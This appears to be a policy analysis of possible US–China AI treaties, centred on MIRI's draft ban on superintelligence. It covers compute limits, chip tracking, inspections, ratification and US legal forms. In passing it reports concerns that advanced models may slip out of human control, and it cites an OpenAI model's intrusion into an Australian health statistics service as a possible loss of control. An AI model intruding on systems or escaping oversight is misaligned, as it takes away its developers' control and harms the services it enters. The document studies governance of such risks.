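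Campaigners for stricter limits have more public support than the L-5 Society did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it. But the L-5 Society was trying to stop a treaty, which takes far fewer senators than approving one.

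### Interests inside China

Chinese officials have recently described the risks of AI in stronger terms. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control. The same month, according to the news site ifeng, the state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system from development to retirement. These statements matter because the Party's leadership decides early which treaties China will pursue, and officials don't usually publish warnings in Qiushi that the leadership rejects.

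Chinese leaders still want AI to drive growth. Lee describes a contest between "security hawks", who distrust American chips, and "development boosters", who want the computing power now. Both might support talks on preventing cyberattacks, but neither has an obvious reason to accept a cap on Chinese models while American ones are ahead. When Amodei called for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Soviet officials were similarly suspicious of the Baruch Plan in 1946.

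Chinese AI companies have their own interests, but any lobbying they do is private. They want better chips, and they have won customers around the world by publishing their models for anyone to download.

Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' "weights", the numbers that a model learns in training, while most of the leading American models are secret. American companies may therefore have more to hide from an inspector than Chinese ones, at least on weights. This complicates a common claim, made by Chatham House, that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights or to the training process. However, neither government has offered to open training methods or the data centres used for training to the other.

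## What proposed AI treaties would forbid, and how they would be checked

The fullest draft of an AI treaty would require the United States and China to open data centres, training code and training data to each other's inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty would ban anyone from building superintelligence until the danger has passed. A council would run it, and at first only the United States and China would be members. MIRI's researchers conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to such a treaty.

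### Limits on training, chips and research

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model:

| Calculations used | Training a new model | Training an existing model further |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
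| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, but training a new one with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, the top limit, would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times that many, and by mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

A company seeking approval would have to submit its training code, data and compute estimate. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and agree in writing. The company could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

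The draft measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared, monitored site, though they could still use it remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members could not sell any to non-members, much as the ozone treaty's members could not sell CFCs to outsiders.

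The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Members could not let anyone fund, teach or publish this work. In the United States, a ban on publishing would raise a constitutional question that the courts have never settled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled.

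If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as aggression. The US Senate has refused to approve treaties with much weaker obligations.

### How long sixteen chips would take

The limits on chips and training are meant to work together. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision calculations a second, so sixteen can do 3.2 × 10^16. MIRI's researchers assume that half of this capacity does useful work. At 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second, an undeclared cluster at the chip limit would need:

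- 7.3 days to reach 10^22, where the approval rule begins
- 73 days to reach 10^23, the limit on further training
- two years to reach 10^24, the limit on new models.

Two years is long enough to deter most people from training a banned new model. The limit on further training is weaker, because someone who wanted to improve an existing model could easily wait ten weeks.

The thresholds also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10^24 calculations today would take two years to train on the sixteen chips. Once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a week. A hundredfold fall would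 take 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, two years if tenfold, and less than 14 months if sixtyfold.

At the threefold rate, lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 would gain only about two years. Slowing research would do more. If the research ban cut the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the hundredfold fall would take more than 11 years. Finke also notes that a cap on compute would not pause AI by itself, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to accept, but without it the training limits would not stay effective for long.

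A threshold that only triggers duties can go out of date for the opposite reason. European Union law places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold meant for a few exceptional models can soon cover many ordinary ones.

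Proposals also differ on how large a training run must be before it is banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four that specify a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest.

### What governments would give up

The MIRI draft would ban the training of more powerful models outright, which restricts future uses more directly than Article 11 of the Moon Agreement, which did not expressly forbid mining. Nobody knows what such models would be worth to medicine, industry or the armed forces.

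The draft's terms are also partly open, as Article 11's were. It leaves many definitions to unwritten annexes and suggests conditions for lifting the limits without settling on any. The technical body could change the thresholds and the list of forbidden research. The United States and China could each veto such changes, which would give them better protection than the 1982 seabed rules offered. Other members would have much less protection because the United States and China could amend the treaty without their consent, so a country such as France or India might reasonably ask why it should join.

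MIRI's researchers acknowledge that, under their draft agreement, the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer. The largest immediate losses would probably fall on American AI developers, whose investors put in money expecting better models than today's, and on the companies that sell them chips and computing power. China would lose the chance to overtake the United States, but it would also stop falling further behind. Many researchers would have to change fields. As a precedent, the draft cites an international centre that in the 1990s paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

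Supporters can argue, as the Moon Agreement's supporters could not, that the forbidden activity could destroy the country that stands to gain from it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country would gain 100 from superintelligence if all went well and lose 1,000 if it ended in disaster. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below one in eleven, or about 9 percent. In a 2023 survey cited in the draft, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. A government could therefore justify either building superintelligence or forgoing it by choosing which researchers to believe.

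If a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, a country that holds back loses the benefits and still faces most of the danger. Even a government that accepts MIRI's view of the risk would therefore want strong evidence that others were complying.

### Narrower rules on incidents and testing

An agreement to report AI incidents would ask for much less. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for this in September 2026, but neither government's text defined an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Some would need one even before anyone had been hurt:

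- An AI system has helped someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Someone has stolen a model's weights.
- A developer has lost control of its system.

The idea comes from World Health Organization rules that require governments to report any case of smallpox. For other incidents, officials would consider how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether it was part of a pattern. The intrusion by OpenAI's model into an Australian health statistics service might have counted as a loss of control.

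The researchers tested their criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five required international coordination, two required an alert and three required no response. One of those three, a case of military targeting, required no response because the criteria follow existing laws in excluding military AI. That is a serious omission for the United States and China, which have the most to fear from misunderstanding each other's armed forces.

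American developers already face similar duties under state law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a California law that gives large developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. But Gomez and colleagues point out that California treats stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft has led to death, injury or property damage. A foreign government would want to know about a theft before it caused such harm.

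A requirement to report AI incidents would not rule out any future use of AI. It would hurt the company that had to admit a failure, and its government if the report revealed a capability the government had kept secret. The rule is modest, but it would be very hard to check, because neither government could know about every incident the other had concealed. It would work best for accidents that both governments wanted to keep from escalating.

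Rules on testing would require somewhat more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk was too high, the developer would have to reduce it before releasing the model widely. This would delay some products and perhaps block a few, and the loss would fall mainly on developers whose models failed.

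A rule that requires testing AI models needs much of the same verification as a ban, because inspectors must confirm that the model tested is the one the company later releases. Secure areas inside chips could help with this without revealing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing chips may not withstand a determined government and that the tests are still at an early stage.

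### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to start by counting chips, which is easier because the industry depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but inspecting a few factories would still cover most new chips.

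Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, and they think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. But Epoch's separate search for large data centres had located only 15 percent of the chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

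The table combines the draft's estimates with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on satellites.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 calculations | Can satellites find it? | When the draft expects registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Not reliably | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

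A site with 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hotel or hospital from above, yet could break the training limit in under two weeks. The estimates in the third column also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

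For smaller clusters, the draft relies on compulsory reporting, sales records and police work. These should work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but much less well if the government is hiding them. The timetable also looks optimistic. Article V gives members 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit into declared sites, but according to the commentary's own table, the smallest of these would not be registered until the second year.

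Future chips might report their location by measuring how long they take to exchange signals with servers in known places. This would expose less than a visit because it would reveal only a rough position. But Scher and Thiergart say this method probably requires better protection against tampering than present chips have. Any complete register would also show each country roughly how much computing power the other's armed forces had and where it was, unless the treaty exempted those forces.

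### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could begin visiting declared data centres almost immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none left. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing some methods first on American chip exports, including video inspections of data centres and audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers. The trial would be useful practice, although China might not welcome one designed to enforce export controls against it.

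Inspectors visiting a site can count the chips and check whether they are switched on, but they can't see what the chips are calculating. They might also learn how a company arranges its equipment or which customers share the building. Managed access, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, could protect some of this information.

Military and intelligence sites are a bigger problem. Many probably have more than sixteen H100s' worth of computing power, and a rival would most expect to find a secret AI project there. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at these sites, so inspectors would have less access to them than to other sites.

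The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China must both approve each one, so either could veto an inspection of itself. An accused country has no such veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An American or Chinese veto would keep inspectors out, though it would look suspicious and the other side might act on that suspicion.

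### Checking what the chips do

To verify compliance with a training limit, inspectors need to know how the chips have been used. Under most proposals, the operator would declare every large job. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs on secure computers and compare the results, then check whether the computing time left unaccounted for was enough for a forbidden run.

The draft's low threshold makes this demanding. One H100 chip would need about 280,000 hours to perform 10^24 calculations. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so a banned run would use only 4 percent of them. In a centre with 100,000 chips it would use 0.4 percent, and the accounts would have to be accurate enough to reveal that gap. If the limit were 10^27, a banned run would occupy all 100,000 chips for almost four months. That would be much harder to hide,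 but the higher limit would also permit far more powerful models.

Several technologies could improve the accounts:

- **Network recorders.** Devices could record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a version that covers all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors would keep a coded fingerprint of the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that the declared jobs matched it.
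- **Power meters and other sensors.** These could help show how hard the chips were working. According to Ansari, software using such readings has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but in cooperative settings where nobody was trying to fool it.
- **Slower connections.** Training usually requires much more data to pass between chips than running a finished model does. Limiting the connections could therefore allow one and prevent the other, without inspectors reading any code.
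- **Counters inside chips.** A protected counter could record how many calculations a chip had done. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

None of these is ready to settle a dispute between major powers. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic because they found a plausible way to address every obstacle they identified. But they agree that many of the devices do not exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

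Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can examine the machines and the code doesn't need a perfectly secure chip. But code, training data and model weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and some could have military uses. The transparency–security trade-off is severe here because a stolen model can be useful to the thief immediately. The draft makes the problem worse by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The risk is somewhat limited because the draft bans any larger training run, so the models under review would be well behind the leading ones.

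If inspectors can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can reliably confirm that chips are off with simple equipment, and the check exposes few secrets. But the owner then loses all the benefits of the chips, including those from permitted uses.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Checks based on people need much less preparation. Governments already run spy agencies and whistleblower programmes, and inspectors already interview staff at nuclear sites. People can also reveal things that no sensor would show, such as the purpose of a project or the existence of a second site.

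Large projects are more vulnerable to whistleblowers than small ones. If each person who understood a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 100 such people would have a 63 percent chance of exposure. With ten people the chance would be under 10 percent. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening them.

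The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. It would also let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers from other member states, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. A rival might therefore notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But a few people with ordinary computers could still research a new method.

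Interviews also have limits. The draft allows the researcher's own government to observe them, and few researchers would accuse their government in front of its officials. Without observers, however, an interviewer could ask about trade or military secrets unrelated to the treaty. Intelligence agencies also have secrets to protect, because proving a violation to others may expose the source.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical and based on chips, network recorders and sensors, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch about 98 percent of violations. In practice the failures would be related, because a site that inspectors never find escapes all three technical layers.

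### Closer to missiles, chemicals or biology?

AI as a whole scores poorly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's variables because its uses are hard to tell apart and widespread. The same chips can train a banned model or run a permitted one, and the same model can help a hospital or an army. That puts AI in the "dead zone" with biotechnology.

Another difficulty, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, is that experts have no generally accepted test, comparable to the INF Treaty's neutron detectors, for predicting whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors can count training compute instead, but it measures the effort that went into a model, not what the model can do.

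Some parts of AI are much easier to check than the whole. Finding the largest data centres is fairly similar to finding missile silos, because both are few, expensive and visible from space. Checking what happens inside a data centre is more like inspecting a chemical plant. Inspectors would compare the chip-hours available with the work declared, as they compare the materials entering a plant with the products leaving it. The owner, meanwhile, would try to protect its commercial secrets.

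Trained models, algorithms and small-scale use are more like biological weapons, which are hard to check. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copies remained, just as it can't prove that nobody has kept a frozen vial of anthrax.

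The closest comparison today for a treaty that limits only large training runs is therefore the Chemical Weapons Convention. Supporters can fairly say that inspectors have handled a complicated civilian industry before, and that AI chips come from far fewer factories than chemicals do. Sceptics can reply that the convention works well only for large quantities of chemicals, and that the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 120 in four years, and checking for it would be much more like looking for germs than inspecting chemical plants.

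Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, all involving better methods or dangerous models. He considers the problems with tracking and monitoring chips easier to reverse.

The draft might also need to cover more than it did in 2025. It allows people to keep running existing models because MIRI's researchers judged them not yet capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. Since then Anthropic has trained Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. If governments decided that models already in use were too dangerous to run freely, inspectors would have to monitor the training of new models and also the use of existing ones, including on clusters far too small for a satellite to find.

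## How to design an AI agreement that leading states could ratify

An agreement much smaller than the MIRI draft would still have to answer the same questions, including who writes it, what it forbids, who has to join and how a member leaves. Earlier treaties offer some evidence on each. Most of the choices that make an agreement easier to ratify also make it achieve less.

### Who writes the text

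The United States and China should probably write the core of the text themselves and then open it to other states. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the nuclear arms treaties that they both ratified, and each could refuse any clause. By contrast, most of the states that helped write the 1982 rules for seabed mining could not mine the seabed themselves.

An AI agreement written by the United States and China alone would have less legitimacy with other countries. India rejected the test ban partly because it thought the nuclear powers were protecting their own advantage, and it could object to the AI rules for the same reason. Other countries could also weaken the agreement in practice, because a company that could not train a model in California might try to train it in India or the Gulf. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to enforce any controls on the supply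 of chips. The United States and China could consult all of these governments without giving each a veto.

It also matters whom the two governments send. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The paper recommends that both sides send senior officials and technical experts. The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that negotiators should also involve companies and senators early, since both will want protections of their own.

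### What to forbid, and how to define it

Narrow prohibitions have a better record of winning ratification from major powers than broad ones. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases in general, but it did ratify the Kigali Amendment, which limits only hydrofluorocarbons. A rule against releasing a model that can help someone make nerve agent would cost companies much less than a cap on all large models.

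A narrow rule pushes effort into whatever it leaves out. The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles of certain ranges but allowed them at sea. A cap on training compute would encourage developers to improve their data and algorithms, or to use more computing power to run each model. MIRI's researchers would object more fundamentally that a treaty on nerve agent does nothing about superintelligence. They may be right that superintelligence is the greater danger, but that doesn't make a broad ban easier to ratify.

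Negotiators also have to decide which terms to settle immediately. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, ask who would decide what "safe" or "fair" means, and cite research finding that people disagree even within a single country about what a well-aligned model is. An agreement could avoid most of these disputes by basing its terms on things an inspector can count, such as chips, calculations or the hours since a theft. But counts only approximate danger, and a company can stay just below any threshold.

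Negotiators can safely postpone defining a term if each state can reject the later definition and keep the rest of the agreement. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed its members to research without binding cuts, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. A government could join the convention and still refuse the protocol. The Moon Agreement also deferred its rules on mining, but its members had to promise to help create those rules without having seen them, which deterred the states that might mine.

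### Who must ratify, and what can start sooner

The test ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named states ratify it, while the Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications from any states and took effect without the leading space powers. An AI agreement could avoid both problems by taking effect once the United States and China had ratified it, and applying to other countries as they joined. If each named state had a 90 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 81 percent with two named states but only 48 percent with seven.

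A two-state rule also has drawbacks. It leaves out countries that may matter later, as the INF Treaty left out China, and it lets either government hold up the agreement indefinitely. Governments can reduce the delay by applying a treaty provisionally, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. The United States took part in the International Seabed Authority on this basis from 1994 to 1998, when its provisional membership lapsed because the Senate had still not acted.

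States can try out checks before they ratify a treaty. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and two years later the Senate unanimously approved the stalled 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. For AI, American and Chinese inspectors could start by trying out power meters and network recorders during the training of a small model that its developer already planned to publish, so they wouldn't see anything secret.

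Such trials cost money, and an engineer who learns how a recorder works may also learn how to fool it. The trials also may not win votes, because they can reassure senators who doubt the verification but won't persuade those who dislike the treaty itself. The test ban's monitoring network grew to more than 300 facilities, yet the treaty has not returned to the Senate floor.

### Secrets, rewards and penalties

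Managed access helped the chemical industry accept inspectors, and an AI agreement would need something similar. It would be harder to design because the evidence of a violation is often the information a developer wants to keep secret. Leicht notes that even a model's size, or the computing power used to train it, may be worth hiding from a rival. To protect such information, inspectors could report whether a training run exceeded the limit without giving the figure. McBride and Thierer doubt that even well-designed access would be enough, since companies refused to give the earliest government AI safety institutes early access to their models.

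A yes-or-no answer is also worth little if the inspected country built the equipment that produces it. Each side could build its devices in identical pairs and let the other choose one of each pair to take apart. That would deter crude tampering, but it probably wouldn't deter a builder from putting the same flaw in both devices.

States also need a reason to join. The ozone treaty paid poorer countries to comply and barred trade in CFCs with countries outside it. An AI agreement could similarly reserve advanced chips for members. That would put strong pressure on countries that import them, but much less on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or on China, which is building its own supply.

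China most wants American chips and models, which are the hardest things for Washington to offer. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any trade of chips for Chinese restraint. They also quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to the best American models "politically radioactive". Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets organisations use Mythos to secure their software. The project began with no Chinese participants and had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026.

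The United States could offer to publish fixes for flaws that its models find in software both countries use. This would make Chinese networks safer without giving China the models. But software companies already publish many fixes, so the offer would be worth much more if governments also promised not to keep useful flaws secret for their own use. The intelligence agencies of both countries would fight that promise.

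### Limits that can change

A limit on training compute would need regular revision to keep up with more efficient training. The ozone treaty let a large majority tighten its schedules for everyone, but in an agreement between two countries, neither can outvote the other. If both must approve each change, the limit will probably stay the same and become less effective.

Negotiators could instead write the reductions into the original treaty, so that the limit on training computation falls every year unless both countries agree to stop it. If the limit started at 10^25 calculations and fell threefold a year, to match the slowest estimate of how fast training is becoming more efficient, it would be about 4 × 10^22 after five years. Sixteen H100 chips, too few for any satellite to find, could do that many calculations in a month.

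So within a few years, the schedule that keeps a limit meaningful also makes that limit impossible to check. Legislators would have to approve five years of cuts in advance, without knowing what the forbidden models might be worth. That resembles the review clause Reagan disliked in the seabed rules, except that here the United States could see the whole schedule before joining.

### How long it lasts and how members leave

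Finke considers a cap on training compute that binds China and the members of NATO. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the "relaxation conditions" under which members could safely raise the cap. The members would then accept those conditions, extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A member could leave sooner, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

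The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest build of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while the outsider caught up. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically do this, but few senators would vote for a ban that the United States could not leave.

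None of the treaties Finke surveyed specified in advance what would show that it had achieved its purpose, so his conditions for relaxing the limits have little precedent. Expert agreement that developers could control much more capable systems would be the most relevant evidence, but governments might dispute it. Several years without serious AI incidents would be easier to confirm. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident, and safe years under the limits would be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

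A fixed term makes ratification easier because it limits what a government gives up. New START also had a fixed term, and its end shows the drawback. Extending Finke's agreement would require both sides' consent, so either side could end it by doing nothing. Companies could also stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the expiry date, and concentrate their lobbying on it.

Leaving an AI agreement could also have much faster effects than leaving a missile treaty. A country with 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre could pass 10^24 calculations within about three hours of its obligations ending. Inspectors would need to keep their seals and cameras in place until the last day of the four-month notice period. The other side would also have to prepare its response during that period, because it would have no time to do so once the inspectors left.

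### Four legal forms in the United States

An American president could make the same promises to China in any of four forms.

| Form | Votes needed | How common | How a later president ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators present | Now rare | Gives notice, normally without a vote |
| Congressional–executive agreement | Majorities in both chambers | Common when Congress authorises it beforehand, very rare when Congress votes afterwards | Usually gives notice; related laws remain until Congress repeals them |
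| Sole executive agreement | None | Less common than agreements under a statute | Gives notice |
| Political commitment | None | Very common | Stops keeping it |

Hathaway's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* reports that the Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year from 1930 to 1999. President Obama submitted 38 in eight years, and the Senate approved 15 of them before he left office. In August 2026, the newest treaty on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list was one with the United Arab Emirates on criminal matters. The last action on it was on 14 January 2025, six days before Trump returned to office.

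A congressional–executive agreement needs only simple majorities, but unless Congress has agreed to a faster procedure, a bill usually needs 60 senators to end debate, which is still easier than the 67 needed for a treaty. It also suits AI because Congress could approve the agreement and order companies to comply in the same law. Hathaway reports that about 93 percent of American agreements get no vote in either chamber after the negotiation, mostly because presidents rely on earlier laws or treaties, or on their own powers. But no existing law clearly authorises a president to agree limits on AI training with China.

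A sole executive agreement would be quicker, but a president can't normally impose new duties on private companies without a law. An agreement limiting military AI would also face the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section, which bars officials from using authority under any Act to commit the country to limiting its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through a treaty or new legislation. A president might argue that this restricts only powers granted by Congress, not those granted by the Constitution.

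The Cato Institute quotes three legal scholars who concluded that the previous three administrations conducted much of their most important diplomacy through political commitments. It adds that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to the scholars' lawsuit. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report important commitments to Congress, but the law exempts those made under defence or intelligence powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). An AI incident channel run by the Pentagon might therefore never become public. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) also found that the State Department had reported nearly a third of 311 agreements and commitments late.

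### Which form would last?

The best evidence on durability comes from Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which followed 7,966 American agreements reported between 1982 and 2012. Treaties stayed in force significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko adjusted for other differences between them. He compares a treaty to a "pinky promise", because a president who makes the effort to win 67 Senate votes shows other governments that the promise is serious.

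Presidents may also save treaties for promises they expect to last anyway, which would account for part of the same result. The data end before the United States left the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Paris Agreement. In the E&E News article *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, law professor Curtis Bradley said that presidents acting alone had made almost all American treaty withdrawals of the past 50 years.

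The Senate could try to prevent this. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* explains the mainstream legal view that a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if its terms allow withdrawal and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a law limits it. Senators could therefore use their resolution to require another vote before withdrawal. In 2023 Congress passed a law of this kind for NATO, the first to bar a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). But the Justice Department claimed in 2020 that the president alone has the power to withdraw. Courts have avoided ruling on who holds that power, so the protection is uncertain.

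China has good reason to care whether a US commitment outlasts the president who makes it. It was a party to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which Trump left in 2018 without needing approval from Congress, and it has watched successive presidents join and leave the Paris Agreement. Chinese officials would presumably expect any US political commitment or sole executive agreement to last only until the next president, and would avoid giving up anything in return that they couldn't quickly take back.

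A law passed by Congress would give China somewhat more assurance. A later president might end the agreement, but the duties on American companies would continue until Congress repealed them. Senate approval of a treaty would show that senators from both parties supported the deal, but China might wait years for the Senate to decide. If China ratified first, as Russia did with the test ban, it might get nothing in return. China would do better to insist that both sides exchange their ratifications on the same day.

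The United States would face the same uncertainty about China, because the Communist Party's leadership can drop a political commitment as easily as a US president can, and probably with less warning.

### Should governments seek a treaty at all?

McBride and Thierer think the United States would be safer without an AI agreement. In their view, illiberal states cheat when their security is at stake, so binding limits would mostly restrain Americans while China caught up. They add that nuclear weapons required scarce materials and negotiators had a clear goal, and that neither is true of AI.

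The Soviet germ programme supports McBride and Thierer's argument about cheating. But the Soviet Union also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched, so the claim that agreements never bind such governments is too strong. Chips are scarce enough to count, at least for now. McBride and Thierer also played down fears that AI would help attackers, about 14 months before Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Their argument about the American lead is harder to answer, because a lead is valuable to the country that has it and the record contains few cases of a major power giving one up.

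Leicht objects mainly to the timing. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and in that time governments may completely change their minds about what AI is for and what they fear from it. His example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once political leaders noticed how much was at stake. The bargains junior officials had made no longer satisfied the people now in charge. Leicht expects useful agreements to come in response to events, such as an attack that used AI or an arms race that has become too expensive. He wants experts to prepare narrow proposals that leaders could adopt piece by piece in an emergency.

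Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, also expect a crisis to bring about the international agreement that summits haven't. Their model is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to tougher international rules for banks. Covid-19 was a larger disaster but led to much less agreement, because governments disputed where it came from and blamed one another. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to help if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, and experts and institutions are already in place to respond.

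Many plausible AI crises would fail that test. If an American model disabled Chinese hospitals, only China would be harmed, and the United States would be blamed. A failure that froze banks in both countries would be more likely to produce an agreement, but nobody can choose which crisis comes first.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings rather than a treaty, and they would start them without waiting for a crisis. Experts would compare how they test models and reduce risks, and neither side would offer anything in exchange. They contrast this with the position of Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants talks to produce some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American AI. Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyberattacks, biological threats and military escalation. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident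 channel but no red lines, which was about as modest an outcome as had been forecast.

The modest approach is limited because each country does only what it would have done alone. That works for better testing, which helps a developer whatever its rivals do. It can't produce restraint that is worthwhile only if the other side shows it too, and treaties exist mainly to secure that kind of restraint.

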